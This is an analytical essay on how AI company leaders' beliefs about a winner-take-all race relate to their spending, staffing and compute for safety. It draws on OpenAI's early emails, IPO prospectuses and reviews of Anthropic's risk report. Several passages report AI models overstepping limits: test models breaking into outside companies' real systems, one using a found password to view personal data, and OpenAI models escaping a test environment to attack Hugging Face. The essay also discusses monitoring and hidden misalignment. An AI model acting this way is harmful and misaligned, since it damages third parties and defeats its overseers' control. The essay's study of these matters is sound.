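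That July another Chinese model, Kimi K3, matched the best American ones, and its makers let anyone download it. A lead of several years was supposed to give democracies time to be careful, and much of that time was gone. Axios reported that Amodei responded by asking for mandatory safety testing and tighter limits on chips and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He was still trying to rebuild the lead over China that his safety plan depended on.

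## What private emails and investor documents show

A leader who expected one company to win everything would have good reasons not to say so in an interview, less reason to hide it from a co-founder, and some reason to tell an investor. We can compare the leaders' speeches with emails from OpenAI's early years, testimony from the lawsuit over its founding, an early Anthropic fundraising pitch, and the IPO prospectuses of Anthropic and SpaceX.

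The email writers weren't addressing the public, witnesses testify under oath, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in its prospectus. But litigants choose which emails to publish. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding mission as a non-profit. His side released emails in which Altman promised to benefit the world. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI responded with emails in which Musk supported its fundraising and pushed it to raise more. The two sides wanted to prove opposite things, so each selection partly offsets the other's bias. But neither side had much reason to publish routine emails about safety work, so we can't use these emails to judge how much attention safety got.

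Prospectuses tend to be pessimistic. US law requires companies to list their risks, and listing them also protects the companies from later lawsuits, as Wang (2026) explained for Reuters. A company loses little by warning of a disaster that never happens. We should therefore give more weight to what a company admits it has done, and to the contracts it has signed, than to its warnings about what might happen.

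### "Someone other than Google"

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could recruit many of the 50 best researchers.

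Altman believed that somebody else would go ahead with AI whatever he did, even before he had an AI company to defend. He didn't say that the first to succeed would stay ahead. The Manhattan Project suggests an enormous but temporary prize, since the United States lost its monopoly on the bomb after four years.

A month later, Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He thought spreading the technology widely seemed safest, and wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", according to The Verge (2026). He also proposed a five-person leadership group that included the two of them, and Musk agreed to all of it, as The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* recounts. Arriving first was a way to make AI safe in this plan, and a leader who reasons like this can sincerely treat speed as a safety measure.

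Google's size also affected how much money the founders said they had. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. Fortune reported that Musk eventually gave the non-profit under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. The announced figure was about seven times what the non-profit received, which is a reason to be careful with any company's public claims about its resources.

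OpenAI had to compete for staff from the start. In December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits huge counteroffers, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

An exchange from January 2016 connects a belief about AI more directly to a decision about safety. Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He argued that in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes far more capable very quickly, someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use OpenAI's published research to build an unsafe AI. He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

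As the more-safety hypothesis predicts, OpenAI's leaders planned to be more careful about what they released because they believed in something close to recursive self-improvement. But withholding research also keeps it from competitors, so a leader who cared only about winning could have made the same plan.

### Who would control AGI

By 2017, OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed far more money than donors would give. They discussed creating a for-profit company, and then had to agree on who would control it. That September, Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He reminded Musk that they all feared Hassabis, in a line that The Tech Emails Files quotes: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." He argued that it would be a bad idea to create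 a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

The founders thought it was possible, though not certain, that AGI would lead to a dictatorship, which is about as extreme as a winner-take-all outcome can be. They took the risk seriously enough to argue over shares and board seats. They were much more restrained in public. In the Charter, published seven months later, OpenAI promised only to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman wrote in 2026 that the wish to control AGI makes people do crazy things, which fits this dispute.

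The founders were arguing about who should own the company, and neither side proposed more or less model testing as a way to settle it. OpenAI's systems in 2017 were nowhere near dangerous enough for a safety delay to set the company back much, so we can't infer from these emails whether the founders would have accepted a delay that did.

In early 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla. That December, after leaving the board, he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" and put its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at 0 percent unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

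OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years later and overtook Google in public attention. Musk's forecast wasn't exactly wrong, because OpenAI's resources did change when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. But the lead that had seemed almost impossible to close lasted only a few years. Well-informed people can mistake an early lead for a permanent one, and they will make decisions based on that belief.

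### The trial in 2026

The case reached a jury in Oakland in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told jurors on his first day of testimony that AI "could kill us all". He traced OpenAI's origin to an argument in which Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species.

Musk's sworn account was much the same as the one he had given on Fox News three years earlier. He had a strong interest in telling it this way, because his lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning a mission to benefit humanity. The 2015 emails are better evidence of what he and Altman believed, since neither knew then that they would end up in court. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, which doesn't depend on whether the founders were right about the race.

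### Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2023

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on Anthropic's fundraising documents. Anthropic planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best AI at the time. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

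Anthropic's pitch describes both a huge prize and a lasting lead, a combination found in none of the leaders' public statements about rival companies. Amodei's public warnings about a lasting lead came later and concerned China. The pitch isn't quite a winner-take-all claim, because Anthropic wrote about "companies" in the plural and expected a small group to get ahead together. That fits Amodei's later public comparison with cloud computing, which leaves out the claim that nobody else would ever catch up.

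One reason to discount the pitch is that a start-up that needs billions of dollars benefits from persuading investors that this is their last chance to back a winner. The prediction has also looked wrong so far, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched the best American ones in July 2026. But if Amodei believed the prediction, holding back a model for six months, as Anthropic did with its first, should have seemed far more damaging to the company in 2025 than in 2022.

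### What Anthropic told the stock market

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times before the sale. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company offered about 801 million of its own shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would have raised between $56 billion and $63 billion.

The co-founders' beliefs matter more at Anthropic than executives' beliefs do at most public companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who covers AI, read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders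 and employees together can overrule the trust.

**Using AI to build AI.** Mowshowitz described Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement. Other passages from the prospectus support much of this. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic also warned that a model acting against its developers' wishes could damage that research or the training of later models. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment, on 2 November, added that the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. In a further amendment on 10 November,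 Anthropic announced that it had met the definition. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

These passages show that Anthropic already relies on AI to build AI and expects to rely on it more. They also describe this as a danger, and Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the prospectus's safety risks, alongside weapons development and cyberattacks. So Anthropic presented the same process to investors as both a source of growth and a threat.

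Mowshowitz also wrote that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported a milder passage, in which Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier AI. Losing business to a better product is an ordinary commercial risk, and a company can recover from it. Even on Mowshowitz's stronger reading, Anthropic expected to lose in that case but did not say that the winner would keep everything.

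Anthropic's sales figures look more like those of a company whose advantage comes and goes. Revenue rose about 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47 percent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', and said the season may also have contributed. According to Mills, Anthropic also warned investors that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If customers can leave that easily, companies are under pressure to release each new model quickly, but none can count on keeping its lead among customers for long.

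On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept *embedded evaluators* (outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access) without waiting for its rivals, but it won't slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does too. This matches what Anthropic had already said in public. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company supported a pause on condition that several well-funded labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions".

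Sharma (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic did tell investors it might delay, restrict or withhold an individual model after assessing it. The economic models predict the same split between dangers a company creates itself and dangers that come from the race as a whole.

Anthropic's safety policy adds a check on the second kind of reasoning. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Sharma reported that the board and the trust must both explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would create much of the risk anyway. This is an unusual precaution against a belief that can be used to justify a wide range of decisions, but it doesn't stop the company from acting on that belief. An outside shareholder who wanted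 to enforce the trust agreement would need 10 percent of the relevant voting power for at least a year.

In a version of its IPO prospectus that reached the press in September, Anthropic admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It also emphasized that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. If customers reliably paid more for safety, as a race to the top requires, a company with Anthropic's reputation should have been able to tell investors so.

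Anthropic didn't estimate the cost of a catastrophe either. It warned that a single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also warned that its models might improve faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures.

Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, while Mills called the same warnings the wildest ever to appear in a prospectus. They were judging the warnings by different standards. A warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is extraordinary for a prospectus, but vague compared with Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Nolan reports that Anthropic described the risk partly as a concern that exists "within our organization", which gives Mowshowitz's view some support.

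Anthropic was more specific about its own failures. It disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model gained administrator access with a password it had found, then viewed someone's personal information. This disclosure is hard to explain as marketing, though a company might have made it only to protect itself from lawsuits.

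### What a delay would cost

Sharma suggested that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay. For a rough estimate for Anthropic, suppose a delay cost it one quarter's revenue growth. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, enough to absorb more than 20 such losses.

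Anthropic can afford to hold back one model for safety, but each contract it signs makes it harder to slow down for years. Rijo reported that the company had signed contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, or about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Nearly all of that is for computing power and infrastructure. Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others.

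With these contracts, Anthropic is also risking money on its beliefs, as overconfident executives did when they kept their stock options. The contracts show that Anthropic expects enormous demand for AI, but not that it expects to be the only supplier, since a company with a third of a huge market would also need a lot of computing power.

### SpaceX and the size of the market

SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, went public that June. It told investors that its businesses could compete for a market of $28.5 trillion, with AI accounting for 93 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The figure estimates what all sellers together might earn, not who will win. SpaceX and Anthropic each gave investors an account of the race that suited what the company was selling. If anything, SpaceX needed investors to believe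 that the leaders could be caught, because xAI had started late. Anthropic had told its investors three years earlier that the chance to catch up was about to disappear.

Musk says in public that AI could kill everyone, but SpaceX warned investors about more ordinary risks from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could attract regulators and harm SpaceX's reputation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in lawsuits, some of which might come from complaints about sexualized images that Grok had generated. The law can make a company pay for unsafe behaviour in this way, but only if the harm has identifiable victims and the company can survive it.

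Prospectuses can also mislead by omission. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 that SpaceX hadn't mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger. Knowing who had left would help readers judge xAI's capacity for safety work.

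### Where private and public statements agree and differ

AI leaders' private and public statements are most consistent about what rivals will do. Altman wrote privately in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and publicly in 2026 that competitive incentives are hard to escape. Anthropic gave investors and the public the same condition for slowing down. Because the leaders made these statements to audiences with different interests, they probably do believe that others will go ahead anyway.

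The prospectus also supports Amodei's account of his own caution. He had said in an interview that Anthropic bought less computing power than his forecasts might justify, in case growth came late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had underestimated its needs. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. This spending helped turn the previous quarter's operating profit into a loss of $567 million.

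Private and public statements differ most on how long a lead would last. OpenAI's founders privately worried about an AGI dictatorship, and Anthropic told investors that the leading companies would become impossible to catch. Neither company has made such a strong claim in public about its commercial rivals, so we shouldn't treat a leader's public silence on this point as evidence that they expect an open market.

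In private, AI leaders also name companies and people as their rivals, above all Google and Hassabis, whereas in public they increasingly name China. The difference may be due more to timing than to candour. The OpenAI emails date from 2015 to 2018, when Chinese labs were much further behind, and OpenAI didn't mention China in its public Charter either.

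## Safety staff, money and computing power

A leader who expects a winner-take-all race still has to decide how much computing power, money and staff to give to safety. Outsiders know about these decisions only from a few published numbers, press reports and the accounts of former employees. Computing power is the best place to start, because every team at an AI company wants more of it and at least one company has published how it divides its supply.

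### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. The figure depends heavily on what Anthropic counted as safety research. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic excluded work that makes a model both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because of these exclusions.

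Leaving out dual-purpose work is the cautious choice, and Westover and Sheffield would also exclude it from their definition for regulators. But including it could change the estimate a great deal. If dual-purpose work used 10 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute, counting half of it as safety would raise safety's share of that compute from 6 to 11 percent.

Older figures give a rough idea of how much the classifiers matter. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at about $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving customers. If safety research took six percent of the R&D amount, it cost about $250 million. Amodei has said that for some models the classifiers cost almost 5 percent as much as running the model. If that were true of all Anthropic's models, the classifiers would have cost up to $135 million, more than half as much as the safety research. This is a high guess,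 and it applies a share from 2026 to spending from 2025, but it suggests that the classifiers are too large an expense to ignore.

News reports disagree about what a second figure published by Anthropic measures. 凤凰网 reported that safety took about 12 percent of the computing used for AI research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all R&D compute, which would not measure safety work at all. If 凤凰网 is right, Anthropic's AI agents use twice as large a share of their computing for safety as the company does overall. That would be encouraging if AI is about to do most of the research, but the two reports conflict, so the claim needs better evidence.

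One week may not represent a whole year, because safety's share of computing depends partly on whether the company is training a large model. Training takes an enormous amount of computing for weeks or months, then stops. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of computing every week, and total R&D use is 100 units in an ordinary week and 150 during a big training run. Safety's share drops from 6 to 4 percent during the run, even though the safety researchers use as much computing as before. Anthropic chose the week, and readers can't tell from a single week whether the company was in the middle of such a run.

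The company was also changing quickly. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A share from July may therefore not describe January or December of the same year well. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down.

Anthropic tracks computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An auditor can check how many chips a company has and what they are running more easily than how much effort its staff put into safety. But Anthropic described its measurements as prototypes, and said that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to let embedded evaluators monitor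 the measurements.

Lifland (2026) proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that every frontier company regularly report how it divides its computing between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The checks matter most for computing that a company leaves out of its reports, since it could use that computing for work it had promised not to do. Until other companies publish comparable figures, we can't use Anthropic's 6 percent to test whether leaders with stronger winner-take-all beliefs give less computing to safety.

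### Why 6 percent of $10 billion is the wrong sum

Josh You reported for Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The figure comes from the company's own accounts, which show $9.9 billion, or 58 percent of revenue, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. If the 6 percent applied to this spending, it would come to about $590 million for the quarter.

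That is almost certainly too high for the safety research Anthropic counted, because the $9.9 billion also pays for serving customers and the 6 percent applies only to R&D. In 2025, R&D took about 60 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing. If that share stayed the same, safety research would have cost about $360 million. Other problems aside, the estimate could vary by a factor of two, from about $240 million if R&D's share had fallen to 40 percent because customers were using so much more, to about $475 million if it had risen to 80 percent.

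There are other reasons the 6 percent may not match safety's share of R&D spending. It is a share of computing, not dollars. About half of the quarter's spending went on expensive short-term contracts, and if safety researchers mostly used the cheaper chips, they accounted for less than 6 percent of R&D spending. The spending total also covers infrastructure, not just computing time. And one July week may not represent a quarter in which the company was buying chips in a hurry.

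The share of computing that a company reports using for safety depends on what it counts as safety and which total it divides by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical company that uses 64 percent of its computing for capability research, 4 percent for other research such as safety, 19 percent for customers and 4 percent for safety classifiers, and leaves most of the rest idle. That company could truthfully report that safety research takes 4 percent of all its computing or 6 percent of its R&D computing. If it also counted the classifiers, it could report that safety takes 8 percent of all its computing.

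Larsen and Dean then move most of the capability computing elsewhere, leaving 19 percent for capability research and 11 percent for other research. Safety's share of R&D compute can now be as high as 37 percent, six times what it was, although the computing for safety research has not quite tripled. Most of the jump comes from doing less capability research. This is useful for our purposes, because a company that slows down to be safer should score well. But a reader who saw only the shares before and after would think the company had hired many more safety researchers.

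When a company is growing, its spending on safety computing can rise while safety's share of all computing falls. You found that Anthropic's spending on computing rises about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. If safety computing doubled every year while the total quadrupled, its share would halve each year. Even by the lowest estimate above, Anthropic now spends more on computing for safety research in six months than it spent on all computing in 2023.

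Whether that counts as investing more in safety depends on what the computing is for. If safety research is like ordinary science, the extra computing should produce more findings, whatever capability researchers are doing. If safety research has to keep up with models that grow more capable every few months, its share of computing is the better measure. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports using the share, because in it the danger depends on how far capability has run ahead of safety.

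Spending on safety staff is harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.9 billion in 2025 on staff and everything else besides computing. If all of that went to staff and one employee in five worked on safety, those employees would have cost $580 million, more than twice the $250 million for safety computing. The one-in-five share is a guess, but the calculation shows why Anthropic could be right that computing understates its safety effort.

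More detailed accounts wouldn't necessarily show how much AI companies spend on safety. Two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed finances when they sold shares in January 2026. Epoch AI used those documents to work out that staff accounted for 15 percent of Minimax's expenses and 23 percent of Z.ai's. But it has no separate figure for safety at either company, because accountants sort spending by what a company bought rather than by purpose.

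### OpenAI's two figures of 20 percent

OpenAI has twice cited a figure of 20 percent for safety computing, three years apart. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promise covered 20 percent of the computing OpenAI had secured by 2023, so it became a much smaller share of the total as the company grew. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that spending on computing would triple again in 2026, to $50 billion. Twenty percent of the 2023 amount would be about 7 percent of the 2024 amount, 2 percent of the 2025 amount and less than 1 percent of the 2026 amount. If "secured" included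 chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the promised amount was somewhat larger.

OpenAI reportedly didn't keep even the smaller promise. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its share of computing power never came close to 20 percent. The researchers never learned how the promise was meant to work, which could have been 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. When Leike resigned that month, he said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

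In August 2024 Altman restated the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. This changed the promise, because "safety efforts" could include filters and tests that OpenAI needed anyway to sell its products, while a team studying how to control future superintelligence has no other source of chips. Trout's distinction between safety work that improves the product and safety work that doesn't applies almost exactly here.

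The second figure dates from August 2026, when OpenAI announced that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). The company said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

If the system covers a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the overhead comes to 5 percent of what the company was using before. If it covers a tenth, the overhead is 2 percent. OpenAI would reach 20 percent only by monitoring everything. Here are the three percentages side by side:

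| Figure | What the company counted as safety | What it compared that with | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6%, July 2026 | Research that serves safety alone | One week of R&D compute | An estimate of past use |
| OpenAI's 20%, July 2023 | The superalignment team's research | Computing power secured by July 2023 | A promise, reportedly broken |
| OpenAI's 20%, August 2026 | Monitoring of its riskiest work | The computing cost of the work monitored | An estimate of added cost |

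The two OpenAI figures also cover different kinds of work. The superalignment money was for research that might have produced nothing for years and that no customer would have noticed. Monitoring checks what today's models are doing, and OpenAI needs it to continue the risky work, so spending on it is partly a cost of competing.

OpenAI introduced it after two alarming events. In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Then on 7 August, an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also paused some of its training, which is better classed with its release decisions.

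This sequence fits the economic models' prediction that fear of catastrophe makes a company more careful when its own conduct creates the danger. Superalignment addressed a danger that lay years ahead and that every company would share, and it lost the competition for chips. Monitoring addressed OpenAI's own models attacking a real company that summer, and OpenAI paid for it. A general shortage of chips at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 could also explain the difference. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know whether OpenAI turned down product teams' requests for chips as often as Superalignment's.

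### How many people work on safety

No two companies count safety staff in the same way, and the best public numbers come from very different kinds of evidence.

The most specific count for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024. He told Fortune in August of that year that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. His count excluded people who worked on the safety of existing products. It is one former employee's estimate, and he had left because he no longer trusted the company. But he was describing colleagues he knew, and several had publicly announced their departures.

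Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024, which means it nearly doubled in under two years. We can't tell from these figures how large the team was or whether its share of the company's staff rose. But DeepMind's team was growing while OpenAI's, by Kokotajlo's account, was shrinking.

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team consisted of only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI's safety team was a tiny fraction of the size of its rivals' teams while it was trying to catch up with them. Musk's estimate of the danger is about as high as Amodei's, but it evidently didn't lead him to build a large safety team. A new company might have fewer staff in every area, but xAI wasn't short of computing power or money.

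Zuckerberg told US senators in January 2024 that around 40,000 people at Meta worked on "safety and security" and that the company had spent more than $20 billion on it since 2016. Most of this effort goes into policing Facebook and Instagram, for example by removing scams and abusive posts. Counting it all as AI safety would misleadingly put Meta far ahead of every other AI company.

| Company | Best public figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
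|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 30 people on AGI safety, falling to about 16 in 2024 | A former employee's estimate | One critic's count, now old |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% in part of 2024 | The team's own announcement | No starting number |
| xAI | Two or three people for most of 2025 | Press report | No official count |
| Meta | About 40,000 on "safety and security" in 2024 | Zuckerberg's testimony | Mostly social media, not AI models |
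| Anthropic | No reliable total | | Safety work is spread over many teams |

Anthropic has people working on alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), safeguards against misuse and tests for dangerous abilities. A count of its safety staff would depend on which of these groups were included, and on whether to include engineers who build the computing systems they all use. Safety staff are probably harder to separate from other employees at Anthropic than at any other frontier company, so it could easily rank either first or last by number of safety staff.

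In their financial reports, Alphabet and Meta give their number of employees and their research and development spending, but no separate figure for AI safety. SpaceX's $530 million reserve for lawsuits reflects what unsafe behaviour might cost the company, so it doesn't count as safety investment.

Job advertisements might eventually provide a more consistent measure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of the openings that Anthropic and OpenAI post. Researchers could use a fixed list of safety-related duties to track the share of each company's vacancies that involves safety, and whether it drops when a rival releases a better model. However, advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it already employs or what it lets them do. The archive also covers only two of the five companies.

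### Teams that OpenAI closed or moved

OpenAI's reorganisations are better documented than its headcount. Its superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its remaining members among its other research groups. Leike wrote that safety "culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

His complaint is direct evidence for the less-safety hypothesis. He was the person best placed to know, and he made it while OpenAI was under heavy pressure from Google and Anthropic. Sutskever's departure is harder to interpret because he had voted to remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier, and might have left regardless of how much computing power his team received.

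In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, who had written with Askell about cooperation between AI companies, left at the same time. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. Another group, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 until early 2026, when OpenAI moved its six or seven members to other jobs.

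A larger change followed in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single executive, Mia Glaese, as vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

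A reasonable argument for such a merger is that researchers who work alongside the people training a model can fix faults early, while a separate safety team may only see the model when it is nearly finished and everyone wants to release it. The argument against it is that one executive is now responsible for both progress and caution, and when the two conflict, nobody below the top of the company has the job of arguing for caution alone. Which effect is larger depends on whether Glaese's team can delay a model over other researchers' objections, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

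A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) described how OpenAI had given the work to senior people in existing teams, with one responsible for biological risks and another for cyber risks. Apparently nobody lost a job. The company reportedly explained the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

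OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story. In both accounts, specialists are in charge of separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team.

A model might be only moderately dangerous in biology and in hacking, but much more dangerous in the hands of someone who combined the two. If each specialist looks at one kind of risk, somebody has to put the results together. OpenAI says Jain does this, but Constantin concluded from the Financial Times' account that no single team has the whole picture any more.

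The models broke into Hugging Face before the reported breakup of the team, so the breakup can't have caused the attack. If anything, the attack gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen the team. The number of people working on catastrophic risk may have stayed the same while their authority changed, so a headcount might not have shown the change.

Other companies have made similar moves that drew less attention. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which worked only on safety, in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. It said they would continue to work on responsible AI there. OpenAI later said much the same about superalignment, another safety-only team that it dissolved while keeping the staff.

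Departures are a poor measure of how much the whole industry invests in safety, because many of the safety researchers who leave one company join a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over some of his responsibilities, also moved to Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI a few years earlier.

This movement also complicates comparisons between leaders. People who care most about safety tend to move to the company with the best reputation for it. Over time that company ends up with the largest safety staff, even if its leader has never changed a budget. The leader's beliefs then seem to predict the company's investment partly because employees chose to work for that leader. Resignations also don't prove that a company neglects safety, since some people resign over problems the company hired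 them to find.

### What the inputs achieve

Even perfect figures for staff and computing power would measure only how much effort a company puts into safety. Someone has to examine the company's safety case to learn what that effort achieves, and someone has done this for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let them do harm without being caught. It also claimed that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, given how it had trained and examined its models. If it was wrong about this second claim, Anthropic said, its monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

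Safety investment should be visible in the second and third layers, because alignment research and training support the second and monitoring supports the third. The first layer depends mostly on how capable the models are.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples missing from the public version, it also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the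 public evidence suggested.

So although Anthropic probably invests as much in safety as any of its rivals, its risk was low mostly for a reason other than that investment. That reason weakens each time Anthropic releases a better model, so the risk could rise sharply over the next two years even if safety's share of R&D compute stayed at 6 percent. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly judged the company's safety culture to be relatively strong but still inadequate.

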